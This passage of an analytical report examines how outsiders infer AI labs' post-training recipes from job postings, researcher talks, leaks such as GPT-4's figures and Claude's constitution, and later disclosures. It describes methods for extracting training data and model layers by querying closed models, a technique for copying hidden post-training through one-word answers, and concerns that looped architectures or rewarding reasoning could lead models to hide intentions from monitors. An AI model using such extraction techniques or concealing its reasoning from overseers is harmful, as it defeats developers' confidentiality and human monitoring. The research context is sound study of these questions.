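The later study covers companies that publish much more. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) examined a June snapshot of listings at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. Their clearest findings concern hardware. ByteDance wanted an engineer to speed up its models with CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, which Wu and colleagues call a smoking gun for its use of Nvidia chips. They also compared the companies' work in eight areas, from coding to wearable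 devices, but none is a training method. Their main claim about post-training is a guess that Chinese labs sometimes use domestic chips for it but rarely use them to pretrain large models.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have all published their algorithms, which makes them a useful check on what such surveys can detect. Each company certainly used its own method, but Wu and colleagues don't mention DeepSeek's GRPO, Moonshot's mirror-descent loss or Alibaba's GSPO. They weren't looking for loss functions, so some of the listings may name one. Companies also have a practical reason to name CUDA in a listing and leave out GRPO. Learning to write fast CUDA code takes years, so they have to ask for people who already can, whereas a good engineer can learn a new loss function after being hired.

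The study also found that Chinese companies asked for 1.6 years of experience on average and American labs for 5.5. The Chinese average is 3.4 among only the listings that give a figure. Hiring people straight from university is one way for recent theory to enter a company, but the postings don't show that it has.

### Skills, projects and production methods

Of eight recent job postings (three from OpenAI, two each from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one from SpaceX), only the SpaceX posting names a particular preference-learning algorithm. The posting, *Model Engineer, Post-Training & RL*, is for the unit that develops the Grok models. It lists "reward modeling, preference optimization (RLHF/DPO)" and reinforcement learning among the problems a new hire might work on.

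The mention of "RLHF/DPO" in SpaceX's job posting doesn't establish that Grok's recipe had both a reward model fitted to preferences and a DPO stage. SpaceX describes the job as work on whatever is most critical at the time, which could include experiments that never reach a released model. "RLHF/DPO" may also be loose shorthand for the whole field. SpaceX tells applicants that they don't need relevant experience, so DPO isn't a required skill. If Grok's recipe did have both, only 18 of the 144 possible recipes counted earlier would remain.

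Anthropic's posting *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* comes closer to describing production. The person hired will train the Claude models that customers use, and the work includes implementing and scaling techniques "like Constitutional AI, RLHF, and other alignment methodologies". In Constitutional AI, a model criticizes and revises its answers according to written principles, and AI judgments replace some human ones. It is fair to conclude that Anthropic has used both Constitutional AI and RLHF in production at some point, but it is harder to say when. An American version of the posting was still on the job board of the investment firm Index Ventures in July (Anthropic, 2026), but companies often leave such text unchanged while the work changes.

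The most informative sentence is in an OpenAI job posting for a team that shapes ChatGPT's character. OpenAI writes that the team turns its ideas into model behaviour through "human data, evaluations, reward models, and post-training". This describes the team's work rather than what applicants should know, and it gives more detail than the GPT-6 Astra system card, in which OpenAI named no source of rewards. But it doesn't show whether people's comparisons trained the reward models, or which GPT models the reward models helped to train. In a more general listing, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist- Personal AGI (Post Training)*, OpenAI says only that the work combines reinforcement learning and products.

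Requests for experience are weaker evidence. In one posting, Google DeepMind asks for a background in supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning *or* reward modelling, and for experience with large data-processing or distillation pipelines. An applicant could meet both requirements without having trained a reward model or distilled anything. The wording suggests that these skills are useful at the company, but it doesn't show that Gemini learned from several specialist teachers. Another Google DeepMind listing does concern production, since the new hire will design and ship safety recipes for Gemini. However, it describes the methods as reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning "and beyond", so it rules out almost no method.

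None of the eight postings names a theorem or lists a background in learning theory as a qualification. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Science of Post-Training and Reinforcement Learning* comes closest to addressing the subject, describing the job as "not a theory-only role". The job is to form a hypothesis, implement it, run strong experiments and decide what to do next. OpenAI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning* calls for people who value "principled approaches", but also simple, tightly controlled experiments. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Code RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026) does list formal methods, a theoretical field concerned with proving that programs are correct, as an optional qualification. Their obvious use is in building the programs that check a model's code.

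The labs also present post-training as a field that still lacks a settled theory. Anthropic wants someone to turn post-training for search "from a craft into a measurable science". A year earlier, OpenAI's *Research Scientist, Science of Post Training* (2025) described a team that advances RLHF through rigorous experiments. This fits the view of Simon and colleagues that theory plays little part in daily practice.

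This support is modest, though. A lab that wants a particular theorist can contact them directly. A doctorate or publication record can also serve as a proxy for theoretical training, and Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Reinforcement Learning* requires peer-reviewed papers in the field and lists preference-based learning as an extra. Google DeepMind's two listings also share several identical lines about ablations and experiments, so their emphasis on experiments is closer to one piece of evidence than two.

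### Where the authors went

Even if labs don't advertise for theory, they may employ the people who wrote it. John Schulman is the strongest case. He was the lead author of PPO and of the TRPO bound, a theorem behind it, and he later helped lead ChatGPT's post-training. According to his Stanford HAI biography, he co-led OpenAI's post-training team from 2022 to 2024 before moving to Anthropic. His career makes it more believable that the theory influenced OpenAI's choice of PPO, but it couldn't have shown by itself that OpenAI used PPO. The evidence for that comes from the InstructGPT paper.

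Records for DPO are patchier. Stackforce's *Archit S*, a third-party profile that matches DPO co-author Archit Sharma, lists Google DeepMind as his employer since September 2024. ML Anthology's *Mitchell, Eric*, a publication list, shows four of the six DPO authors (Eric Mitchell, Sharma, Stefano Ermon and Chelsea Finn) as co-authors of a 2026 paper about adapting models to individual users' preferences. This indicates that they still work on the subject, but not who employs them.

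Some theory came from researchers who already worked at closed labs. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues were at Google DeepMind when they published IPO, and Tang and colleagues were there when they compared online and offline training. Theorists from neighbouring fields have also joined such labs. Zhao, who won an award for work on learning from several data distributions at once, now works on language models and reasoning at OpenAI.

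These careers show that the ideas were available inside the labs, where they could spread without being cited. But a theorist at a lab may work on evaluations, or may have been hired for writing good code. Theorists may also know best why a method isn't worth using. Sharma, who co-wrote the DPO paper, lists the fact that DPO doesn't use online data among its properties in a Stanford lecture, *The Post-Training Frontier*.

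Employing someone who works on a given kind of theory is weak evidence that a theorem of that kind influenced a lab's recipe, because large labs hire so many machine-learning researchers that most would probably have such a person anyway. Suppose, as before, that the chance of influence is 10%, and that 90% of influenced labs and 60% of the others employ such a theorist. (These figures are invented, like the earlier ones.) Of 1,000 imaginary labs, 90 influenced labs and 540 others would have one, so learning that a lab has such a theorist would raise the estimate from 10% to about 14%.

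Hiring a researcher would be stronger evidence of influence if the recipe changed soon afterwards in the direction of that person's work. Outsiders can see when a closed lab hired someone, but not when it changed its recipe.

### What researchers say about recipes

A statement from someone who trained a model could settle questions that a job title can't. Its value as evidence depends on whether the speaker saw the training, whether the statement is specific enough to be wrong, what the speaker gains by making it, and what they have promised not to reveal.

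Confidentiality promises limit what researchers at closed labs can say about their work. OpenAI's legal notice to applicants for *Researcher, Synthetic RL* includes keeping non-public information confidential among the job's duties. Such obligations usually continue after someone leaves. An employee who describes a current post-training recipe in detail has therefore either broken a promise or received permission, in which case the company chose what to reveal.

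The part of Sharma's lecture called "Peeking into frontier post-training" reviews public work on unreliable reward models, verifiable rewards and Constitutional AI. He may know a good deal about Gemini's recipe from his job, but the lecture is no better evidence of it than a well-read outsider's would be.

Two of DPO's inventors also credit it only with influencing open models, whose training recipes are public, though both had reason to claim as much influence as they could. Sharma says DPO helped open-source models improve, and presents ChatGPT as an example of RLHF. Mitchell, in an MIT talk titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, similarly credited DPO with catalysing the open models Zephyr and Tülu. Closed labs may have used DPO less, or the speakers may not have known how much those labs used it or may not have been free to say.

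Scott Geng's account of Olmo 3 is much better evidence. In slides published with the RLHF Book, he traces the delta learning hypothesis from experiments to the finished model. He has an interest in his hypothesis succeeding, but he saw the work firsthand, and readers can compare his account with the released data.

Kevin Lu worked on reinforcement learning and synthetic data at OpenAI before joining Thinking Machines, another AI company. His post there, *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025), details a method for distillation on a student model's own answers, with a loss function and pseudocode. The post is evidence about Thinking Machines' research but not about OpenAI's. Agarwal and colleagues had published on the same idea in 2024, so Lu could have learned it outside OpenAI.

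The table compares these statements with two others, Schulman's interview from around 2022 and a claim by Nathan Lambert about GPT models.

| Statement | Saw the training? | How specific? | Possible incentive | Limits on speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng on Olmo 3, RLHF Book slides | Yes | Names the changes to the data | Credit for his own hypothesis | Few, since the recipe is public |
| Schulman on collecting fresh comparisons | Yes | Describes the procedure, without settings | Little that is obvious | Employed by OpenAI, which had published the basic pipeline |
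| Sharma on frontier methods | Perhaps, but the lecture uses public work | Names methods, not models | Credit for DPO | Employer's secrets |
| Lu on distillation | Yes, at Thinking Machines | Gives the loss and pseudocode | Attention for a new employer | Former employer's secrets |
| Lambert on GPT models | No sign of it | Names the method, not the models | A tidy history of the field | None known toward OpenAI |

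### Lambert on the latest GPT models

Lambert wrote on a slide in his Cornell talk on 20 November 2026 that "latest GPT models" use multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which one model learns from several specialists. If he is right, this is one of the most specific public facts about OpenAI's current post-training, and it would cut the number of possible recipes from 144 to 72.

Lambert has led the post-training of several open models and now runs Trillium Labs, a nonprofit that works on post-training. People at OpenAI may well have talked to him, but he didn't say that they had. The claim is a few words in brackets at the end of a list, and the slide gives no source for it. Ten days later, *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (Lambert, 2026) described the talk as a reflection on his own research and didn't mention GPT.

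OpenAI's documents neither support nor contradict Lambert's claim. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*, a 2026 newsletter issue from DeepLearning.AI, lists that family's training methods as undisclosed, and the GPT-6 Astra card gives no more detail. Lambert may also have inferred the claim from what open developers do. In June, notes on Interconnects for his discussion with Timbers already described multi-teacher distillation as a pattern across the 2026 frontier. If his claim rests on the use of the method by Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Nvidia, it isn't additional evidence for readers who already find it plausible for that reason.

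The claim is probably true, because the method solves a problem that any lab faces when it trains one model on many skills, and Lambert had little to gain from inventing an example. But it is weak evidence for anything further. The slide presents Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash as the origin of the method and the other models as its successors, but that order comes from publication dates, and OpenAI could have used something similar earlier without announcing it. Even a confirmed date wouldn't show that the 2011 theorem on imitation learning played any part.

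## Leaks, court records and traces in model outputs

Lambert volunteered his claim about GPT models, but other details of closed models have come out against their developers' wishes, through leaks and experiments on the models. These leaks and experiments have revealed a good deal about architecture and training data, but very little about why a developer chose one training method over another. The main exception is a document that a user extracted from Claude, in which Anthropic explains part of its approach.

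### The GPT-4 figures

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size when it released the model. Four months later, Patel and Wong (2023) described the model in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The article was partly behind a paywall, but its details soon leaked to Twitter and Pastebin. According to The Decoder's summary, *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), GPT-4 is a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers. It has 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each and uses two at a time.

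The numbers are at least consistent, since 16 times 111 billion is 1.78 trillion, but OpenAI did not confirm them. Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) recounts that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, mentioned a 1.8-trillion-parameter model called "GPT-MoE" in a 2024 keynote, and that many people took it to be GPT-4. Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI, so Huang may have known the real figure. But the same number had been circulating for eight months, and Nvidia could have picked it up that way.

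The article also suggests hardware limits as a reason for the design. SemiAnalysis calculated that a machine with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips could not serve a trillion-parameter model at about 33 tokens per second if every token used every parameter. It put the practical limit at roughly 300 billion feed-forward parameters. Two experts have 222 billion in total, so using only part of the model for each token would keep it affordable to run. This explanation is plausible, but the analysts inferred it from hardware costs, and OpenAI may have had other reasons. It also addresses only the model's architecture, not its post-training.

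If the leaked figures are right, OpenAI faced a problem in post-training, because tokens can switch experts during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek and Qwen later handled this problem in different ways, but the figures don't show what OpenAI did about it.

### The document inside Claude

In late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss noticed that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked about its system message (the instructions a model receives before a conversation), sometimes included a section called "soul_overview". Models often invent such sections. But the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reported that Weiss regenerated the response ten times and found only one difference, a missing parenthetical.

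That consistency was good evidence that the model had memorized the text. If each token of a 1,000-token passage had a 99.9% chance of coming out the same, ten regenerations would all match about once in 22,000 attempts. This assumes the software picks tokens at random. If it always picks the most likely token, even an invented passage comes out the same every time. But the consistency couldn't show what Anthropic had used the text for, and Willison held off writing about it until someone at the company confirmed it.

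Amanda Askell, an ethicist at Anthropic, soon confirmed on X that the document was real and that Anthropic had used it in training, according to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character*. She said this training included supervised learning. Anthropic released the full text, which it calls Claude's constitution, on 21 January 2026. It runs to more than 35,000 tokens, over ten times the length of Opus 4.5's published system prompt, according to Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026).

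This is the best-confirmed of the leaks and the only one about post-training. It still excludes none of the 144 recipes counted earlier, because supervised fine-tuning is compatible with all of them. A model could also grade answers against a written constitution during reinforcement learning, but the constitution's existence doesn't show that Anthropic used it that way.

The constitution gives a reason for a training choice. Anthropic writes that it prefers cultivating judgment in Claude to imposing strict rules, partly because training on rigid behaviour might generalize badly. Outsiders could learn this from the model's training text because Anthropic had decided to explain itself to the model. A lab has no similar reason to train a model on an explanation of its loss function. Anthropic's reason is also a hypothesis about generalization and doesn't depend on any of the theorems about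 preferences.

### Reports about Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. Other outlets identified the technique as recurrent depth, or looping. A looped model passes each token through the same block of layers several times before it produces any text.

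Accounts differ on how much OpenAI confirmed. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping, which would confirm that it used looping. But Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused" without denying the use of recurrent depth. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* reproduces his statement, which doesn't mention looping, and traces the claim of limited use to The Information's own article.

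Pachocki stated that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, so any numerical estimate has to rely on the earlier leak. If GPT-4 has 120 layers, each token in Astra passes through between 60 and 240. Both a 60-layer model that runs its layers twice and an ordinary 120-layer model would fit that range. The statement therefore limits how much hidden computation Astra can do per token but doesn't settle whether the model uses looping.

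Even if the report is right, OpenAI's reason for looping would still be unclear, because looping has several possible advantages. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing, and adds that hiding some of the reasoning makes a model harder for rivals to distill. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka describes a saving in memory instead. Nanbeige 4.2, a small open model, runs its 22 layers twice, so it works like a 44-layer model but takes up the memory of a 22-layer one. The second pass nearly doubles the computing per token. Kahn and Raschka can both be right, since Kahn compares models of equal performance and Raschka compares models of equal size, but a lab short of memory would have a different reason for looping than a lab short of computing.

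The idea's origin is just as uncertain. The flyingpenguin blog post *OpenAI Astra “Secret Technique” Actually a Decade Old* dates it back about ten years. The Information compared Astra's technique to a 2025 paper by Geiping and colleagues, while Raschka traces looping to a different paper, on models that adjust the number of passes for each token. Raschka also suspects that the reporters may have misunderstood the method, because reusing layers doesn't by itself hide the written reasoning.

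### What Pachocki explained afterwards

Pachocki said OpenAI would share more about Astra's architecture later. His essay of 6 September, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), doesn't mention recurrent depth, but it reveals more about OpenAI's reasons for its training choices than the leak did.

The essay explains why OpenAI tries not to reward or punish what its models write while reasoning. If training scores only the outcome, it gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning, so people can monitor that reasoning. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to protect it from this kind of pressure, and secondarily to prevent distillation. This is a first-hand account of a specific choice, but he wrote it about two years later, and he had just been defending OpenAI's record on monitoring. His reason is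 an informal argument about incentives, and he cites no theorem for it.

Pachocki also describes two approaches developers currently use to train models to behave well. In the first, another AI usually checks the model's actions against a preference model, a specification or a constitution, and the result determines the model's reward. The second relies on what the model learned in pretraining, for example by training it on specially written data. The first approach covers both options in the earlier table for scoring tasks that no program can check, so it doesn't narrow the 144 recipes either.

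Pachocki warns that the reward-based approach depends heavily on the "coverage of training oversight". He means that training has to include enough kinds of situations, which any engineer might say without having read a proof. A reader looking for traces of theory could confuse this with the idea in the coverage theorem, but Song and colleagues use "coverage" for a ratio between the probabilities that two models give the same answer.

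He calls the study of modern AI largely an experimental science and writes, "We do not have a satisfactory theory of generalization". He adds that OpenAI works on "principled algorithms" and testable predictions, but that its large training runs sometimes surprise it. His account supports the view of Simon and colleagues that theory plays little part in daily practice. A particular theorem could still have influenced a particular loss function, since a team can fix a biased gradient without having a theory of generalization.

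### Court records

A lawsuit could produce better evidence than any leak. A court can make a company's researchers testify under oath and make the company hand over dated internal messages, which would show whether a team discussed a theorem before it planned an experiment.

Whether court records reveal why a company chose a post-training method depends on what the case is about. *Musk v. OpenAI* concerns OpenAI's nonprofit mission and its founders' promises, so the lawyers have little reason to ask why the company preferred one loss function to another. The copyright cases against AI companies mostly concern which works the companies copied and what their models reproduce. Post-training could come up there if a company trained its model not to repeat protected text, but even then the lawyers would be asking whether the training worked.

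The trade-secret suits by Elon Musk's company xAI are the most relevant cases, because a training recipe can be a trade secret. But describing the recipe in a public filing would destroy its secrecy, so the most relevant passages are likely to be under seal. The public files of such cases therefore probably contain little about algorithms, but the exhibits and transcripts still need to be searched, because a single unsealed email could be more informative than everything else in them.

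### Recovering training data

Weiss found Claude's document largely by accident, but researchers have also recovered training data systematically. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) showed that this was possible with ChatGPT, even though OpenAI had post-trained the model to converse and to avoid repeating such text. The recovered text shows what data a model was trained on, but not how the developer trained it.

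*Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes experiments that recovered post-training examples from both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most earlier work had counted an example as recovered only if the wording matched. The 2025 study used embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A maths problem could therefore count as recovered even if it came back with a different name or a rearranged sentence. By the study's conservative estimate, even approximate matching of the wording would have missed at least nine-tenths of the recoverable data. A base model trained on the recovered data achieved a meaningful part of the original model's performance.

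The study covers only open models. With a closed model, outsiders can't compare outputs with the original dataset, so they can't easily tell a loosely remembered example from an invented one. Looser matching makes the two harder to distinguish, because a model can easily invent a typical maths problem that resembles a real one.

Recovered data could still sometimes be useful evidence of influence. A dataset of model-written answers graded against a rubric, for example, would show something about a lab's methods. But recovered data would probably give a poor picture of preference data, because DPO makes rejected answers less likely and a model should seldom repeat them. The telling feature of Olmo 3's preference data was that the rejected answers came from a very weak model, and someone who recovered only the preferred answers would miss this.

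Outputs can reveal architecture as well. According to TweakTown's *Researchers break into OpenAI's and Google's AI models revealing hidden secrets*, thirteen computer scientists recovered one layer of closed OpenAI and Google models by querying them. The team did not publish the exact size of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and warned both companies, which added defences.

### Traces in unrelated word choices

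A model's post-training also affects choices unrelated to the training task. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, tested how much an outsider can learn from these choices. They used DPO to make a private copy of a public model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, better at programming. They then tried to pass the improvement on to a fresh copy of the public model without showing it any code.

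The researchers looked for everyday prompts on which the public model gave two ordinary words nearly equal probability, each between 48% and 52%. In one case, it gave "tie" 50.44% and "jacket" 49.56%. A change of only 0.018 in the log-odds reverses that order, whereas reversing a 90% to 10% split takes a change of 2.2. The private model answered "jacket". They collected 5,664 one-word answers like this and trained the fresh copy to give the same answers.

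The fresh copy then scored 51.2% on HumanEval+, a programming test that runs the code a model writes, about the same as the private model. A control copy, trained on the same prompts and words but with the pairings scrambled, scored 45.9%, which is 5.3 percentage points lower (95% interval 1.2 to 9.6). When the researchers repeated the experiment with five newly trained private models and three training runs for each, the copy trained on the real pairings scored higher in all 15 comparisons, by 4.8 points on average. Each answer is a choice between two words, so it carries at most one bit, and all the answers together carry at most 708 bytes.

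The word choices also reflected what the private model had learned and how strongly. Answers from a model trained on science helped most with science, and the same was true for code. An outsider could therefore learn something about what hidden post-training contained by asking a few thousand harmless questions.

The method needs the public model that the private one was built from. It could work on a company's private version of an open model, but OpenAI and Anthropic haven't released the base models behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude. The method also reveals little about which loss was used to train the private model. That model learned programming through DPO and the copy learned by simply imitating single words, yet they scored about the same.

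### Different losses, the same model

Zhang and colleagues write the private model's parameters as $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\theta_0$ is the public model and $\delta$ is the change made by post-training. The model's answers depend only on this sum. If two losses lead to the same $\delta$, nobody can tell them apart by questioning the model, which statisticians call an identification problem.

The theory of preferences is full of near-identical results of this kind. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives them probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, and after training the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. A has become twice as likely and B half as likely. The formulas behind DPO and χPO can be solved for the difference in reward that would make this model the best one:

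| Penalty | $\beta$ | Reward of A minus reward of B | People who prefer A, under Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 1 | 1.39 | 80% |
| KL | 2 | 2.77 | 94.1% |
| KL and chi-squared | 1 | 2.89 | 94.7% |

All three rows describe the same trained model. Someone who knew every probability in both models still couldn't tell which penalty the lab had used or how strong it was. If they also knew the labellers' choices, they could tell the first row from the other two. Telling the last two apart would take thousands of comparisons, and would work only if the lab had trained all the way to the optimum, which labs seldom do.

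The same applies to IPO, since a DPO run that happens to end at IPO's target gives the two answers the same probabilities as IPO would. IPO's squared loss and χPO's term $z + \log z$ are two of the most specific traces of theory in a recipe. They are easy to see in a published formula but may be undetectable in the finished model.

Real models answer millions of different prompts, and models trained with two different losses will rarely behave the same on all of them, so some losses may leave traces in a model's outputs. The original GRPO penalizes long wrong answers less per token than short ones. A model trained with it might therefore write longer answers when it is wrong than when it is right, even on the same question, and an outsider could measure this by asking one question many times. But a model may also write more when it is stuck, whatever loss it was trained with. Suppose, using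 invented figures, that 70% of models trained with the length bias show this pattern and 50% of other models do too. If the chance that a lab used the biased version was 50% beforehand, finding the pattern would raise it to only 58%.

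## What later disclosures showed

Nobody can check outsiders' guesses about a lab's methods while the lab keeps those methods secret. In a few cases, though, the lab or someone with access to it later published some of the details.

### Search and step-by-step rewards in o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The company said that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to make good use of its chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer, but did not name the algorithm. OpenAI also showed that scores on competition maths rose with more training and with more time spent on each answer.

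Many outsiders suspected a more elaborate method. Some thought o1 used tree search, working through many possible solutions the way AlphaGo worked through moves in Go. Others thought OpenAI had used a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution.

People who guessed that OpenAI's o1 used step-by-step scoring and tree search had reasonable grounds. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had tested step-by-step scoring in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), using about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. A model wrote many solutions to each maths problem, and a reward model picked one. The chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of problems when the reward model was trained on step labels, and for 72.4% when it was trained on final answers. OpenAI also employed Noam Brown, who had built poker programs that depended on search. In November 2024, a team at Alibaba released Marco-o1,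 an attempt at a model similar to o1 that did use tree search.

That same month, in a talk called *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter sorted the public theories into four groups: search, step rewards, teaching a model to correct its own mistakes, and guess-and-check, in which the model samples many answers and learns from those that pass a test.

Later statements by OpenAI's staff best fit guess-and-check. In December, OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese wrote on X that o1 was "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and that its successor, o3, came from doing more of the same. A month later, DeepSeek got comparable results with R1 by rewarding final answers, after its attempts at search and at rewarding individual steps had failed. Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, then said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas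 behind o1.

The guess that o1 searches a tree while it answers was wrong. The guess about step rewards is still open, because McAleese's description would also fit a model that was trained with a score for each step.

I suspect the literature misled people. Outsiders had to reason from what OpenAI had published, and a lab's papers are a biased sample of its methods.

In 2023, OpenAI published a good paper on training with step-by-step labels. If it later found that checking final answers worked as well, it had less to write about and a competitive reason not to disclose it. Anyone who infers a lab's training recipe from published research will tend to overestimate how much of that research the lab used, including theorems about preferences.

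### Whether pretraining had stalled

By late 2024 many people believed that pretraining had stopped yielding improvements. That December, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end because the supply of internet text was finite. In November 2025 SemiAnalysis wrote that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a widely deployed frontier model since GPT-4o.

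The data that could test this came out on 22 November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5. The loss is measured as log-perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A loss of 0.91 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of $e^{-0.91}$, or about 40%.

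GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (37%) and GPT-4 about 0.91 (40%), according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, at about 0.76 (47%), began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

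The belief that pretraining had stalled was a fairly accurate description of 2023 to 2025. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss, so most of OpenAI's progress between them came from post-training and reasoning. Raschka takes the same chart as support for his view that pretraining never plateaued. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, helps to reconcile the two views. Its loss of 0.876 was clearly below GPT-4's, so more pretraining still lowered loss, but OpenAI built most of its other models of that period on bases about as strong as GPT-4's. Outsiders had noticed the stall, but those who attributed it to a hard limit were wrong about the cause. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help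 to show whether additional compute was yielding less improvement or OpenAI was using less of it.

The measurements have weaknesses. OpenAI used a small set of held-out code from its own codebase, and it changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 950 tokens instead of 1,000, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as before would have a loss of 0.958 per token instead of 0.91, because each token covers more text. If OpenAI did not correct for this, part of the flat stretch could hide real improvement.

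Pretraining loss also leaves out everything this report calls post-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, made that point on 4 December when he answered Pachocki with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared loss with AECI, the company's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists these figures for OpenAI's models:

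| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If GPT-4o and o1 share a base model, as their equal loss suggests, then new post-training and longer thinking added 15.5 points. GPT-4.5, which had stronger pretraining, gained only 10 points. This is some of the best public evidence of how much post-training has mattered at OpenAI, but it does not show which algorithm was responsible.

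### Claude's training compute

On the day Kaplan's article appeared, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people often overestimate how much computing Claude models need. Most of the models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

One outside estimator showed his working. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov recalled his guess that Anthropic had used $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations to pretrain the Opus 4 models. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token:

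$$C \approx 6ND$$

Nesov had assumed about 650 billion active parameters ($N$) and 120 training tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens in total ($D$), which gives $3.0 \times 10^{26}$. After the disclosure he lowered the parameters to 450 billion and the tokens per parameter to 60, which gives $0.7 \times 10^{26}$. He also changed his assumptions about the number format used in training and how efficiently the chips run. McCandlish's statement doesn't show which of these assumptions were wrong. It also doesn't cover every model, and Nesov notes that the largest ones may have used more.

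McCandlish credits better algorithms with much of the recent growth in capabilities. Theory could therefore have contributed more than the old compute estimates suggested, but algorithmic progress in this sense can mean any way of getting more from the same compute, including trial and error.

The mistakes about pretraining and compute concern scale, which people can start to estimate from prices, chip counts and the speed of a model's answers. Even so, Nesov's guess for the Opus 4 models was probably at least three times too high. People guessing at an algorithmic detail, such as a loss function, have no such quantities to constrain their guesses.

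Safety also gave both companies an unusual reason to publish. Pachocki conceded that competitors could learn more about OpenAI from the numbers, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. McCandlish made a similar trade-off over the compute figure, according to IT之家. This reason probably doesn't extend to explaining why a lab preferred GRPO to PPO, since it is hard to think of a safety measure that would need that explanation.

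### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had privileged access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up research and development there. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, which comes to roughly half a person-year. METR interviewed about 15 employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what else it saw: metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, scores of internal models, and forecasts for a future one.

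METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other labs' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Like a claim about a theorem's influence, this estimate depends on what would have happened otherwise. On the simplest reading, AI supplied 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate. Readers can't check the 80% because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works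 at METR but took no part in the project and had not seen the full text.

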